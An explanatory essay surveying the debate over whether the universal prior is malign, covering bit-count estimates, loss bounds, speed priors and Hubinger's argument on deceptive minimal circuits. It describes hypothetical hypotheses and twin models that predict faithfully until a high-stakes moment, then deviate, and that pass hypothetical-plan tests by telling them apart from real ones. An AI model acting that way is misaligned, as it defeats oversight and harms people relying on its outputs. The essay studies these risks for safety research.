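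One commenter objected that if it is useful to predict some string, there should be a simple reason, and that reason should provide a short way to compute the string without any scheming agents. Christiano answered that a camera which a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other spot on Earth, "just more important". This is convincing for physical coordinates, but if a program could specify what makes the camera important in a few bits, it could use that description to locate the camera.

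Xu estimates two further parts of the saving. Reasoners care most about learners whose reference machine gives the reasoners' world a short program, since those learners give that world the most weight. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to bother with, which saves another 10 bits. These 30 to 40 bits are in addition to whatever the reasoners save by looking only at places where someone uses a universal prior. On their own, they would not offset a 96-bit route.

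Xu also gives a far larger figure, a megabyte or more, for the information in the learner's data implying that someone is using a universal prior, that the decision is important, and that a particular reference machine is involved. Every program that fits the data would then be at least a million bytes long. Perhaps 10 to 1000 of those bytes would specify the reasoners' world, and the rest could be used to make its inhabitants interested in this one decision.

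This figure is hard to use. A megabyte of data doesn't require a megabyte of program, since a short program can print a very long string, and the universe may have a short program. If picking out important uses of the prior took a million bytes, the anthropic update could be worth millions of bits, and the guesses of 20, 30 and 10 bits would hardly matter. Xu acknowledges that the reasoning behind the estimate may be backwards.

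### Why no rival does better on average

Christiano has a more general argument that doesn't require counting the bits in a pointer. Let q be the distribution of the data that people feed into universal priors when they make important decisions, and suppose the reasoners broadcast samples from q. The distribution that the data come from has the lowest average log loss. So no other predictor does better than the reasoners on average across these uses, and any rival that beats them on some records must do worse on others.

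The reasoners' starting weight therefore limits how far behind they can be. If they start with a billionth of the total weight, on average they are never more than about 30 bits behind everything else in the prior combined. Christiano guessed that their starting weight exceeds one in a million or one in a billion, if we ignore programs that do nothing interesting. He called this "absurdly high" for anything in the prior.

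The inequality is a theorem, but the starting weight is a guess that Cohen disputes. The argument applies only to reasoners who control their program's whole output and have made it match q. Cohen accepts that worlds with reasoners may have a weight of one in a billion, but thinks that reasoners who meet these conditions have far less. The theorem also limits only how far the reasoners can fall behind, and doesn't show that they lead. A rival that spreads its predictions over the important records in the same way would lose nothing to them on average, and would beat them if it started with more weight.

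### A harmless program that makes the same update

Cohen's main objection is that such a rival exists. The anthropic update is a calculation, and a program can carry it out without containing any reasoners. The program would generate possible worlds, producing simpler ones more often. It would search them for places where someone uses a universal prior to make an important decision, and print the data that this person's learner receives. In the woman's case, it would keep printing her ratings, because it contains no reasoners who would want to print anything else.

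Cohen compares the length of this direct program with that of the malign route, step by step. Choosing the woman's record from the important ones takes the same number of bits either way, so those bits cancel. Cohen also leaves out the bits needed to get past the most basic outputs, such as an endless string of zeros, because both routes would need them.

| Step | Cohen's estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
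|---|---|---|
| Reasoners evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has printed nothing yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| The reasoners guess a channel that works | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to copy the data of important learners | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Malign route in total** | **96, later 81** | **47–277, later 44–187** |
| **Direct program** | **30** | **18–100** |

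With the first set of estimates, the direct program is 66 bits shorter, which gives it odds of about 70 billion billion to one. With 25 bits for the channel, it is 51 bits shorter, which gives it odds of about two quadrillion to one. Either way, the malign hypotheses would have almost no influence.

The estimates are less certain than these odds suggest. Cohen meant each range to have a 50% chance of containing the estimate that another hour of thought would produce. If every step of the malign route came out at the bottom of its range and the direct program at the top of its own, the malign route would take 47 bits and the direct program 100, which would put the malign hypotheses 53 bits ahead.

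That reversal requires the two sides to move in opposite directions, but Cohen expects the ranges to be fairly correlated. If everything came out low, the direct program would lead by 47 to 18, and if everything came out high, by 277 to 100. Cohen's numbers therefore favour the direct program unless it turns out to be much longer than expected while the malign route does not.

This comparison doesn't include the intended model. That model could be 200 bits longer than the malign route, as in the example with coordinates, and the learner would still be safe if the direct program were 66 bits shorter than the malign route. Cohen therefore thinks that the length of a pointer to a camera on Earth is irrelevant. Premise 4 compares the malign hypotheses with the intended model, and they may well get more weight than it does. But to control the predictions, they also have to outweigh every harmless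 program that fits the data.

The reasoners can't escape this by choosing fewer targets. If they aimed at only one important record in 128, they would gain 7 bits on each of those records, but any particular learner would have less than a 1% chance of being targeted. If different civilisations picked different targets, only one in 128 would aim at the woman's record, which would cancel the 7-bit gain. Christiano agrees that the result is close to all or nothing. The reasoners control every important prediction if the malign route is shorter. If the direct program is shorter, they might take over a few, but only a tiny fraction unless the two lengths were very close.

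### Whether the direct program is really short

Cohen doesn't know how to write the direct program, but presumes that it is short because the idea behind it is simple. The English phrase "data that matter to someone's decision" can be short because English speakers already know what people, data and decisions are. The program would have to recognise them in the raw workings of worlds with unfamiliar physics, and Cohen's 30 bits have to cover everything it needs to do so.

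Part of the anthropic update is to favour learners who use a particular reference machine. Christiano argues that this is difficult to build into a program directly, because the program has to contain a description of that machine in the machine's own language. He expects this to be much longer than a description of the simplest worlds with reasoners, since even a simple interpreter for a language is usually longer than the shortest universes one can write in it.

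The reasoners get this information from the fit between their own physics and one kind of machine, so it needs no description. The forum writer interstice calls the resulting reduction in description length the lexical update, in *Clarifying The Malignity of the Universal Prior* (2020). In later discussion, interstice acknowledged wrongly assuming that the reasoners would need extra description twice, once to adopt our idea of what is important and again to find our world.

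Christiano persuaded interstice by writing out what each side pays. For the reasoners, the weight that reaches the woman's record is the product of two probabilities:

- the probability of our world under the learner's prior;
- the probability of her record, given that someone is using this reference machine to predict.

The intended model needs both of these and two more:

- the probability that a given place in our world is one where someone makes important predictions;
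- the probability that such a person uses this reference machine.

Each additional factor reduces the intended model's weight. Our world's probability is a factor on both sides of the comparison, counted once for the reasoners and once for the intended model.

interstice then restated the argument as a comparison with a direct program. Suppose a short function takes a machine as its input and lists all the places where someone uses that machine as a universal prior, ranked by importance. The direct program has to supply the machine's description. The reasoners don't, so they save its whole length.

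Their gain from this is limited, because the direct program could omit the machine's description. It could instead list the users of every universal prior, whatever their machines, though most of its predictions would then go to the wrong users. If one user in a million to one in a billion has the right machine, the direct program loses 20 to 30 bits. The lexical update is then worth at most 30 bits against this version of the program, even if the machine's description is thousands of bits long. With the 20 to 30 bits added, Cohen's direct program would take 50 to 60 bits. It would still beat a malign route of 81 or 96 bits, but by as little as 21 bits.

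Cohen also doubts that the reasoners avoid the overhead. They have to evolve, and any world where an advanced civilisation can live must support general computation. Worlds where simple calculations arise on their own should then be at least as common as worlds where life does, and Cohen counts the anthropic update as a simple calculation. Christiano had already considered this point, and Cohen allows that people's intuitions may reasonably differ.

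The reasoners might also judge which worlds matter by a better standard than the reference machine provides. Suppose specifying our world takes 100 bits on the most natural machine but 160 on the one the designers happened to choose. The intended model needs all 160, while reasoners who had worked out the better standard might need only 100, 60 fewer. Cohen replies that a direct program could use the better standard too. Christiano himself, in the discussion with interstice, called the idea of a "real" measure of simplicity slippery.

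### Looking for signals

Christiano responded to Cohen's table by proposing another program. Cohen's malign route simulates one world until reasoners evolve, and works only if they guess the output channel correctly. Christiano's program could instead scan many possible worlds for a pattern that reasoners could have made deliberately, and print what it encodes. It might look for the string that occurs most often, or for data in the highest-energy events. This would replace the first three rows of the table. It could also remove most of the fourth, because a scan for something that rarely occurs except on purpose skips civilisations that don't send signals.

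Christiano finds it "extremely likely" that describing the most convenient pattern for sending a message takes fewer bits than describing an important data stream, because the senders can adapt to whatever is easy to describe.

Cohen agreed that scanning would save many bits compared with the first three rows, but thought the scanner would need additional parts. Many civilisations would be sending signals, so the program would have to combine them or decide which one takes precedence. It would also have to turn physical patterns into bits. A scan for important learners may not be much harder than a scan for signals, since the important worlds are probably the ones that contain reasoners. A narrower description doesn't always take more bits. Cohen notes that "prime numbers" is a simpler description than "numbers with fewer than six factors", although every prime has fewer than six.

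Cohen's preliminary guess was that the two scans are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Suppose the scan for signals takes 30 bits, the same as the direct program, and the reasoners still need 15 bits for deciding to copy the data and 5 for deciding to deviate. The malign route then takes 50 bits, 20 more than the direct program. If the scan for signals is 15 bits shorter and the 15 bits for copying are no longer needed, the malign route takes 20 bits, 10 fewer than the direct program. The direct program's lead of 66 bits therefore becomes something between a lead of 20 and a deficit of 10, and Cohen had not ruled out any of the changes behind this shift.

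### One planet and a trillion copies

Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, argues that each simulated Earth has about the same weight as the real one if both follow the same laws of physics. Wei Dai pictures the simulations as physical reconstructions of Earth that contain hidden nanobots. This argument doesn't depend on a simpler world or a clever channel.

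The simulators gain their advantage by running many reconstructions, and a trillion put them 40 bits ahead. Wei Dai adds that civilisations at about our stage must fairly often go on to run such simulations, since otherwise the few that do would have to make up for all those that don't. The second condition he adds is that the simulators must be able to keep the number of reconstructions high. He suggests that they could shut down each one some time after intervening in it and use the resources to start a new one from an untouched copy.

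In the comments, Wyeth denies that a civilisation with a trillion simulations gets a trillion times the weight of a civilisation with one. Whether this is right depends on how many bits it takes to point to each simulation, because the weights of all the pointers into a world can't add up to more than the weight of that world. If a single simulation took only 10 bits to specify, more copies could multiply its weight by at most 1024. If each copy is an ordinary planet that takes 300 bits to find, a trillion copies can have a trillion times the weight of one, a gain of about 40 bits. Wei Dai's reconstructions are ordinary planets, so they can get this full gain.

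The same limit applies to every malign hypothesis. Its effective length can't be shorter than the program for the reasoners' world, however many copies or channels there are. If that world has the same laws as ours and equally simple starting conditions, the malign hypotheses' advantage is at most the length of the pointer to the woman's record. They would therefore pose little risk to a learner with a very short pointer to its own data.

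Some losses also have to be subtracted from the 40 bits. Cohen's estimates for copying important data and for deviating total 20 bits. If the simulators spread their interventions evenly over a million moments, only a millionth of the copies deviate at any particular moment, which subtracts another 20 bits. Honest and dishonest predictions would then have equal weight at that moment. With a million times as many copies, the dishonest predictions would be 20 bits ahead.

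### What a pointer to a decision-maker costs

Wyeth reduces the comparison to whether it takes more bits to specify the laws of the simulators' universe, Adversaria, than to point to the particular decision-maker in ours. Wyeth at first rejected the malign argument because a hypothesis that goes through Adversaria must also specify the decision-maker's planet. But Adversaria's inhabitants only care about influencing decision-makers, so the malign hypothesis gets most of the pointer without extra bits. The universal prior doesn't favor data from decision-makers over data from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud, so the intended model needs bits to specify that its data come from a sensor on a robot or attached to a brain.

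Wyeth then argues that this can't take many more bits than Adversaria's physics. Intelligent life evolves in Adversaria and fills its universe, so a program that already contains Adversaria's physics can define intelligence in a few more bits. An honest program could include that physics only to define intelligence, and then use the definition to point at an intelligent being in our world. It would need the bits that specify Adversaria, just as the malign hypothesis does, but nobody in Adversaria would decide what it prints. The malign hypotheses therefore can't get much more weight than honest programs like this one.

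This program is similar to Cohen's direct program, and it supports Cohen's side of the argument. Instead of assuming without explanation that importance is a simple concept, it gives a way to obtain part of the definition. But "whatever fills Adversaria at late times" picks out certain patterns in Adversaria's physics, and the program still has to recognise the same kind of thing in ours. If Adversaria were a grid of cells, its inhabitants would resemble a woman at a keyboard only at a very abstract level, and the program would need code to specify that level. The inhabitants themselves can make the comparison by thinking about it, which adds nothing to the length of their program.

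A harmless program that looks for decision-makers would also have to handle Wei Dai's reconstructions, each of which contains someone who appears to be using a universal prior for an important decision. If the program counted these copies along with the originals, it would print the simulators' interventions as part of the data. It could ignore learners whose decisions have no effect outside a simulation, but it would then need a definition of having an effect, and the bits used to specify that definition should be counted in Cohen's 30.

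### Which terms matter most

Several of the disputed numbers could be badly wrong without changing the outcome, unless the two sides are already close. If one civilisation in a billion chose to deviate, rather than one in 32, the malign hypotheses would lose 25 bits. Xu's two guesses together account for 30 to 40 bits, and nobody has suggested that either is wrong by a factor of more than a few thousand. However, if no civilisation chose to deviate, the malign hypotheses would get no weight at all.

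The output channel is a much larger source of uncertainty. Its range in Cohen's first estimate is 18 to 150 bits, wider than the ranges for the other four steps of the malign route combined. Replacing a guessed channel with a scan for signals changes the result by dozens of bits, and in Christiano's made-up example of cameras and high-energy events, the reasoners had an advantage of 400 bits.

The result depends even more on the shortest harmless way to point at the woman's record. With bare coordinates, this takes over 300 bits, and the malign hypotheses could easily be 200 bits ahead. If a program can pick out important records with Cohen's 30 bits, the malign hypotheses are 66 bits behind. Both figures use the same estimate for the malign route, so the 266-bit difference comes entirely from the harmless pointer.

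Christiano calls the quantitative question a "blow-out" in the reasoners' favour, while in Cohen's table they lose by an enormous factor. Christiano and Cohen disagree mainly about how long two programs would have to be, one that finds important data streams and one that finds deliberate signals. Neither has written either program for any particular reference machine. A working version would put an upper limit on the minimum length, but a shorter version might always exist, and no general method can find the shortest.

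## What more feedback can and cannot rule out

Nobody can compute the bit gap, and the feedback record doesn't settle whether malign hypotheses will influence the learner. The loss bound guarantees that a learner with a universal prior will in the long run predict almost as well as the intended model, however far ahead the malign hypotheses start. But it limits only the learner's total loss, and simulated reasoners who want to influence a few important decisions can do so within that limit.

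### How many mistakes the bound allows

Suppose the intended model is K bits long and the feedback is deterministic. The intended model then predicts every rating with certainty and has zero loss, so the learner's total loss is at most K bits. The learner loses at least one bit each time it gives the true rating a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most K times, however much feedback it receives.

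A K of one million bits is not especially large, since Xu's guess of a million bytes would make it eight million. Even so, the learner could give the truth a probability of one half or less up to a million times. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for a record of ten thousand thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because a learner that gave both ratings equal probability every time would lose 10,000 bits, which is 1% of what the bound allows.

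In practice, the learner will predict much better than a coin flip, because the bound also applies relative to every shorter program. If a crude model of the rater is 2,000 bits long, the learner loses at most 2,000 bits more than that model does. But crude models are right mostly about routine ratings, which the reasoners have no reason to falsify.

We get a tighter limit on future mistakes by applying Sterkenburg's version of the bound to the learner's current weights, since it holds for any starting weights. Suppose the malign hypotheses lead the intended model by 20 bits and nothing else still fits the data. The intended model then has about a millionth of the weight, and the learner can lose only about 20 more bits. It can therefore give the truth a probability of one half or less at most 20 more times. If all the malign hypotheses deviated together, that one mistake would use up the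 20 bits and permanently eliminate those hypotheses.

Twenty mistakes hardly matter if the learner recommends films, but some mistakes can't be undone, and log loss treats a wrong prediction about a film the same as one about a city's water supply. Cohen and colleagues note in their paper on imitation learning that earlier theory assumed environments that restart, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. In the paper's example of a travel agency, a client who insists on Michelin stars leaves after a single restaurant without one. A bound of twenty mistakes doesn't help if the learner's first mistake is to install software that takes over the city's computers.

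Two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* disagreed about how much the bound helps. One used it to argue that a computable relative of the universal prior would behave well. The other replied that programs with goals also predict well on average, so they stay well within the bound. The second commenter added that such programs can delay a false prediction indefinitely, and was willing to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of how error bounds could rule them out.

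### What agreement does to the odds

The odds between the malign hypotheses and the intended model don't change while both predict every rating equally well. But more feedback eliminates reasoners who can't simulate the human well enough. Suppose they predict one woman's noisy ratings slightly worse than the intended model does, losing an extra hundredth of a bit per rating. If the malign hypotheses start 20 bits ahead, their lead is gone after 2,000 ratings, and after 10,000 they are 80 bits behind. A long and detailed record therefore makes the attack harder, but not for reasoners who can simulate her exactly.

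Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a related result that involves no simulated reasoners. They consider an imitator that has learned from trusted humans by Bayesian updating. For every model of the humans, they construct a twin that behaves identically until some event that has not happened yet, and then pursues a fixed goal. The twin's program is longer by the bits needed to describe the event, the goal and a way of pursuing it. If these take 50 bits, the twin starts with 2^(−50) of the original's weight. Both programs make the same predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of training before then changes that fraction.

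These twins have a hard-coded switch, so each has far less weight than its honest original. The paper warns that an agent trained to maximise reward while staying close to the imitator can exploit even that small weight. Malign hypotheses don't need extra bits for a switch. If they outweigh the intended model, they continue to do so for the same reason that the twins continue to have less weight than their originals.

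### A thousand possible moments

How soon the malign hypotheses lose their lead depends on when they deviate. Suppose they lead by 20 bits, which gives them 1,048,576 times the weight of the intended model, and there are 1,000 moments at which a deviation might be advantageous. Suppose also that a different thousandth of the malign weight deviates at each moment. The real human never does anything unusual, so each deviation eliminates the hypotheses that made it.

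At every moment, the predicted chance of a deviation is the weight that deviates then, divided by all the weight that is left.

| Moment | Malign weight left beforehand | Predicted chance of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 0.1% |
| 500th | 50.1% | 0.2% |
| 991st | 1% | 10% |
| 999th | 0.2% | 50% |
| 1,000th | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The predicted chance rises as the undisturbed record gets longer. After 500 moments, half the malign weight is gone, but this reduces its 20-bit lead by only one bit. Even at the last moment, the remaining thousandth of the malign weight outweighs the intended model by more than 1,000 to 1. The intended model gets all the weight only after that moment also passes normally.

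For a learner that predicts ratings, most of this period is fairly safe. With a 0.2% chance of deviation, if the panel would rate a plan 5 and the deviating hypotheses predict 100, the learner predicts about 5.2. An imitator that samples its actions is riskier, because the small chances accumulate. By the end of the 500th moment, there is a 50% chance that it has at least once done what the reasoners wanted, even if someone adds the human's real choice to the record after every moment.

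Suppose instead that all the malign hypotheses deviate at the same moment, say the 700th. The learner predicts the first 699 moments perfectly, so designers who examined them would find nothing wrong. At the 700th, it expects the deviation with a probability of about 99.9999%. From the 701st moment onwards, no malign hypotheses remain. The total loss is 20 bits, as with an even spread, but all of it comes from one prediction.

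Reasoners might well choose the same moment, since they all want to act when the stakes are high, but those with different aims may care about different decisions.

### Why interventions should become rare

Wyeth gives a reason to expect the danger to fade. Predicting an intervention at a particular moment requires singling out that moment, and few moments have short descriptions. At most 1,023 can have a description shorter than 10 bits, and about a million can have one shorter than 20 bits. In a record of a trillion moments, at most about one in a million has a description that short. Moments simple enough to single out must therefore become rare, and a learner that keeps observing moments without an intervention should eventually conclude that nobody will intervene.

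A program that already computes the city might need few bits to specify "the first time the city lets the learner install software", even if the date itself would take many bits to specify. But the counting argument still applies, because the city keeps making important decisions, and it generally takes more bits to single out the ten-thousandth than the first.

This might work slowly. Suppose the first important moment gets half of the malign weight, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and the k-th a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)), so that the fractions add up to one. If the malign hypotheses start 20 bits ahead and nothing unusual happens, the predicted chance of a deviation is 50% at the first moment, 9% at the tenth and 1% at the hundredth.

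So the learner soon expects much less interference at any one moment, but the malign hypotheses outweigh the intended model for far longer. After a hundred moments without interference, they still have about 10,000 times its weight, and the weights become equal only after about a million such moments. With one important decision a month, that would take 87,000 years. The fractions are invented, and others would give a different time.

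Wyeth calls the counting argument "pretty cut and dry" but doesn't think it answers Christiano. The complexity of the available moments grows very slowly, so the possibility of an intervention could influence the learner for many years, particularly around important decisions.

The theory of unprecedented events supports this caveat. The simplest event that has yet to occur becomes more complex as time passes, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity eventually grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car developers, who have enormous datasets and still encounter unprecedented road conditions all the time.

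### Restarting from undisturbed history

Wei Dai's simulators might keep their influence for longer, because they replace each disturbed copy of our world with a fresh one. Wei Dai argues that if every new copy starts from the latest undisturbed history, the simulations' combined weight doesn't have to fall relative to the real world's, no matter how many ordinary observations the learner makes.

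In the example with 1,000 moments, restarting would replace the weight that the malign hypotheses lose at each moment. The predicted chance of a deviation would stay at 0.1%, and the malign hypotheses would still be far ahead after the thousandth moment.

The loss bound shows that this can't go on forever. A learner loses about 0.0014 bits each time it gives a deviation a 0.1% probability and doesn't see one. If the intended model is 20 bits behind, the learner can lose only about 20 bits in total, so the probability can stay at 0.1% for at most about 13,900 moments.

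A restarted simulation doesn't add new weight to the prior. The programs that read from it were there from the beginning, with fixed weights, and each deviation permanently removes some of that weight. Restarting can still delay the learner's recovery for a long time if the simulators have enough copies in reserve. With a lead of 200 bits, the limit would be about 139,000 moments. So Wei Dai's suggestion makes waiting for more data less practical, but Wyeth's conclusion about the very long run still holds.

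### Ordinary cases and extraordinary ones

In all of these calculations, the malign hypotheses lose weight only at moments when they might deviate. A million routine ratings of news summaries, for example, are no evidence against a hypothesis that deviates only when someone is about to hand over control of a water supply.

Designers could seek the missing evidence by asking the panel to rate hypothetical plans for installing control software. But the reasoners are simulating the designers too, so they can see that nobody intends to carry out these plans. They can match the panel's rating of every hypothetical plan and deviate when the city is about to act on a real one. Hypothetical plans test the reasoners only if the reasoners can't tell them from real ones, and reasoners who know exactly how the panel will rate a plan can probably also find out whether the city has scheduled the work.

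It would be safer for the panel to rate the real plan before the city acts, because the rating would reveal a false prediction in time. Imitators that ask the human whenever their leading models disagree rely on a similar idea. Without such a check, the first test of the learner's prediction may be the decision that the reasoners were waiting for.

The learner can't test predictions about actions it never takes. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant points out that this makes threats more durable than promises. If the learner installs a program because it expects simulators to reward it, and no reward comes, the hypothesis that predicted the reward loses weight. If it instead expects them to punish it for refusing, and so never refuses, it never finds out whether the punishment would have come, and the threat remains credible. Another participant replied that promises can also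 do lasting damage, because the learner may have to do something irreversible, such as handing over all its power, before it finds out that there is no reward.

### Differences that never reach the record

Hypotheses about threats and delayed deviations differ from the intended model in ways that could be observed. The muman hypothesis, on which the rater only pretends to be human, may differ from the intended model only in what the rater wants. In that case, no number of ratings changes the odds between them. Waiting for interventions to become rare also doesn't help, because the muman hypothesis doesn't depend on an intervention at any particular moment.

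## Whether the argument applies to learners that could be built

Simulated reasoners live in computable worlds, so they can't run a universal prior any more than we can. In 2024 nostalgebraist based an objection to the whole argument on this. When reasoners search other computable worlds for learners to influence, they can only find learners that use a computable stand-in for the prior. Christiano's argument gives the reasoners' program a lot of weight in the universal prior, which they may not be able to understand. It doesn't show that the program has any weight in the stand-in, so they may have no influence over the learners they can understand.

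### Worlds that simulate themselves

The reasoners can influence a stand-in only if their own program is one of the programs it runs. If they simulate a learner that uses the stand-in, their simulation contains a copy of their own world, which contains another copy, and so on. Each copy runs more slowly than the one around it, because the outer world also has to compute galaxies and programs unrelated to the learner.

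Suppose a civilisation appears when its world is 10 billion years old and immediately starts such a simulation. The copy of its world advances by one year for every thousand years outside. If the learner reads its output from year 15 billion of the copy, the civilisation sees the copy reach that year only when its own world is 15,010 billion years old, far too late to decide what to write in year 15 billion.

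The reasoners could try to predict the learner without simulating it step by step. nostalgebraist concedes that this might work for finding the output channel, since a learner that has used a channel once will probably use it again. Working out what they want the learner to believe would be harder, because they would have to forecast its world over a very long time.

nostalgebraist's other point is about speed. The stand-ins that people find practical will favour fast programs, and the reasoners' program is extremely slow. A commenter added that if we approximated the universal prior by running as many programs as we could afford, malign hypotheses would contribute exactly nothing, because none of them would get as far as printing its output.

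### How much the reasoners have to understand

Another commenter replied that people often influence a process without being able to reproduce it. Suppose a government recruits ten experts to advise it on a decision. One of them can guess how the government will decide whom to trust and where the other nine are weak, and so get more than a fair share of influence without being able to reproduce the government or the other advisers.

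A third participant pointed out that the other nine experts can make the same guesses, so each has to reason about what all the others will do. The defender of the example answered that this makes it an ordinary game, which the best player will tend to win.

nostalgebraist's answer was that an approximation can be very close and still leave out what matters. Air has very little viscosity, but a calculation that sets the viscosity to zero leaves out the thin layer of slowed air around a wing and gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. Treating the reasoners as if they could compute the universal prior may be a mistake of this kind. In the idealised case, the prior inside their world is the same as the prior outside it, so there is one loop to make consistent. With approximations, the reasoners use a rough version of the prior, which contains reasoners who use a rougher version, and someone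 would have to show that this series settles down. nostalgebraist also saw no reason to think that the first approximation would be close, since one computable program is standing in for something uncomputable.

The commenter thought the idealisation was probably harmless, though without great confidence. A chess program has to model an opponent who is modelling it, and it plays well even if it treats the deeper layers of this reasoning as random moves. The commenter also mentioned reflective oracles, which Christiano helped to develop. These mathematical devices answer questions about programs that can themselves query the oracle, and they avoid contradictions by answering at random where necessary. Someone else objected that the random answers might reduce any message from the reasoners to noise. The dispute stayed open because neither side had a formal model.

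### Steiner's oracle

Charlie Steiner, who wrote one of the posts listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, described a way around the self-simulation problem in 2022. Suppose a learner's world is computable except for an oracle that returns the universal prior's predictions. The reasoners can't compute the oracle's answers, but they can simulate the world until someone first consults it. They then know what data that person will supply, and can write the same data in their own world, followed by the continuation they want.

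Steiner expected to find that the prior isn't malign, because simple worlds seemed too scarce to manipulate all the complicated ones, but rough estimates changed his mind. Like Xu, he concluded that the best honest hypothesis computes the whole universe and points to the observer. Describing the universe might take a few hundred bits. But the pointer has to distinguish one observer from all similar observers in every branch of a quantum universe, which could take about 10^8 bits for a human.

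The reasoners only have to choose among people who use the oracle. If someone uses it once in the history of our universe, specifying that person takes few bits beyond those needed to describe the universe, and the reasoners win easily. If everyone uses it all the time, the reasoners have to make the same choice as the honest hypothesis, so they lose their advantage. An unusual user, such as the first person to find an oracle and stake a crucial decision on it, would still be in danger. The reasoners' saving would be much smaller if a similar first user appeared in most quantum branches, because they would then need many more bits to choose one branch.

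Steiner nevertheless concluded that the malign prior is "not a big deal" for AI safety, because nobody has an oracle. The learners we can build don't respond to programs they can't run. They could still reason about what the inhabitants of such programs would do, but Steiner thinks it is very hard to reach a useful answer without running the program.

### Reasoning about programs too slow to run

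A commenter asked Steiner why this would be so hard, since we can speculate about what simulators would want. Steiner replied that a simple universe doesn't have to produce creatures with simple desires, and gave humans as an example. Even if the learner knew what the simulators wanted, it would still have to work out which string of bits would bring it about. Steiner allowed for exceptions, such as an oracle connected to a bomb that would destroy the universe if the oracle printed a 1. In that case, we could reasonably expect the simulators to avoid printing a 1.

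Taylor is less reassured. According to *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a hypothesis doesn't have to represent the aliens' universe. It can reason abstractly about the probability that the Earth is one of their copies, and this reasoning can be short and fast. A reader asked how such a hypothesis would know what the aliens had written without simulating them.

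A learner might conclude by abstract reasoning that somebody is probably simulating it, but that conclusion by itself changes few predictions. If the learner gives it a probability of one half and considers a million different interventions equally likely, each intervention gets a probability of one in two million. To do much harm, the learner also needs some idea of what the simulators want, as in Matolcsi's example of simulators who all want us to hand power to an AI that serves them.

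Simulators also have less motive to attack a learner that reasons abstractly. nostalgebraist notes that if a learner considers only what civilisations do in general, no single civilisation gains anything by sending a message, because the learner never looks at that civilisation in particular. Each civilisation would have to choose as if it were deciding for all those like it. Kosoy expects the attack to work against most AI systems that reason abstractly about the world, whether or not they use a universal prior. For that to happen, the learner must be able to work out the simulators' aims, and the simulators must act on its general expectations.

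### Penalising slow programs

A designer could make the learner prefer fast programs on purpose. A speed prior gives a program less weight the longer it runs. In the version that *exorcizing the speed prior* describes, a program's weight is

2^(−length) / running time,

so doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit to the length. This penalises a malign hypothesis for all the time it takes to evolve a civilisation, and then for the time the civilisation spends simulating other worlds.

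The penalty is mild, though. Suppose a malign program is 400 bits long and runs for 10^100 steps. The running time adds about 332 bits, for a total of 732. A fast model of the woman who rates news summaries might be 100,000 bits long and run for a trillion steps, which adds about 40 bits, for a total of 100,040. The malign program would still have vastly more weight. If the designer instead added one bit for every trillion steps, the fast model would total 100,001 bits and the malign program more than 10^88.

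Cohen and Christiano argued about whether a steep penalty would be enough. Christiano worried that fast, accurate models of our world are long, because they are full of approximations and special cases. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to write down and a good fast approximation takes a million. A program could start with a reasoner who discovers the laws and then works out the approximation from them. That program would need far fewer bits than one with the approximation written into it, and it could be fast enough once the reasoner had finished.

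Cohen replied that a program can do this kind of science without having goals. "Do science" should be shorter than "do science, then betray the user at the right moment", and computing the betrayal also takes time. Christiano asked for a concrete example of a search procedure that finds good approximations and is not slower or longer than every agent that could do the same job. Cohen suggested that a powerful heuristic search might be one, since the algorithms most useful to humanity tend to have short descriptions, but he didn't have a complete algorithm. Christiano thought the penalty clearly works only when it depends almost entirely on running time rather than length. How steep it must be also depends on how much computation the world's physics takes.

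*exorcizing the speed prior* gives an argument for Cohen's side, though it calls the argument "very fake". Suppose a problem has a 30-bit answer. A program can find the answer by trying all roughly one billion possibilities, but the speed prior penalizes that running time by about 30 bits. Writing the answer into the program instead makes it about 30 bits longer, so searching has no advantage. If intelligence always required either brute-force search or stored knowledge, an intelligent agent could never have more weight than a program that contained the agent's conclusions.

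A commenter showed why the assumption fails. Solving a system of linear equations by trying every possible solution takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Gaussian elimination is much faster and has a short description. Methods like this give a program that thinks an advantage over one that stores the answer, and an agent with its own goals might use them.

### Searches inside fast programs

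Christiano's *Open question* suggests that an even stricter standard, using the smallest circuit that performs a task, might exclude such agents because that circuit has no room for unnecessary scheming. Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), which reasons about circuits that learn, argues that this standard might not exclude them.

The smallest circuit that handles a large collection of tasks, such as "classify this image, given these training examples", may contain a general search method instead of a separate solution for each task. Such a circuit searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well on the current task, then runs that policy. Hubinger combines all the tasks into a single larger one, for which the smallest circuit is the same. If the easiest good policy to find for one of the original tasks is deceptive, the circuit finds and runs that policy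 when given that task.

The circuit itself isn't malign, since it only searches for a policy that works. But selecting the circuit for its small size doesn't make its inner search select for small circuits too. That search might favor policies that are short to describe but slow to run, which would bring back the problem the designer wanted to avoid.

The proof assumes that search is the smallest solution for some set of tasks, and that the search goes wrong on at least one of them. Hubinger supports both assumptions only informally. A commenter doubted that search is ever the most efficient solution. We train image classifiers because we don't know how to write good ones directly, but the smallest circuit can contain anything that works, even if nobody could have found it. Hubinger answered that a table of solutions grows with the number of tasks, while a learning method doesn't. For finding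 the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, for example, it is hard to see what would beat a method that repeatedly moves downhill. The commenter accepted this for tables but still expected direct rules of thumb to beat a general search. Another commenter noted that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property of a circuit's behaviour.

Even if Hubinger is right, the dangerous policy comes from a search that the circuit carries out and isn't a malign hypothesis. Its goals may have nothing to do with other worlds or universal priors. A speed penalty could therefore eliminate hypotheses that contain alien civilisations and still leave the designers with a different kind of hidden optimiser.

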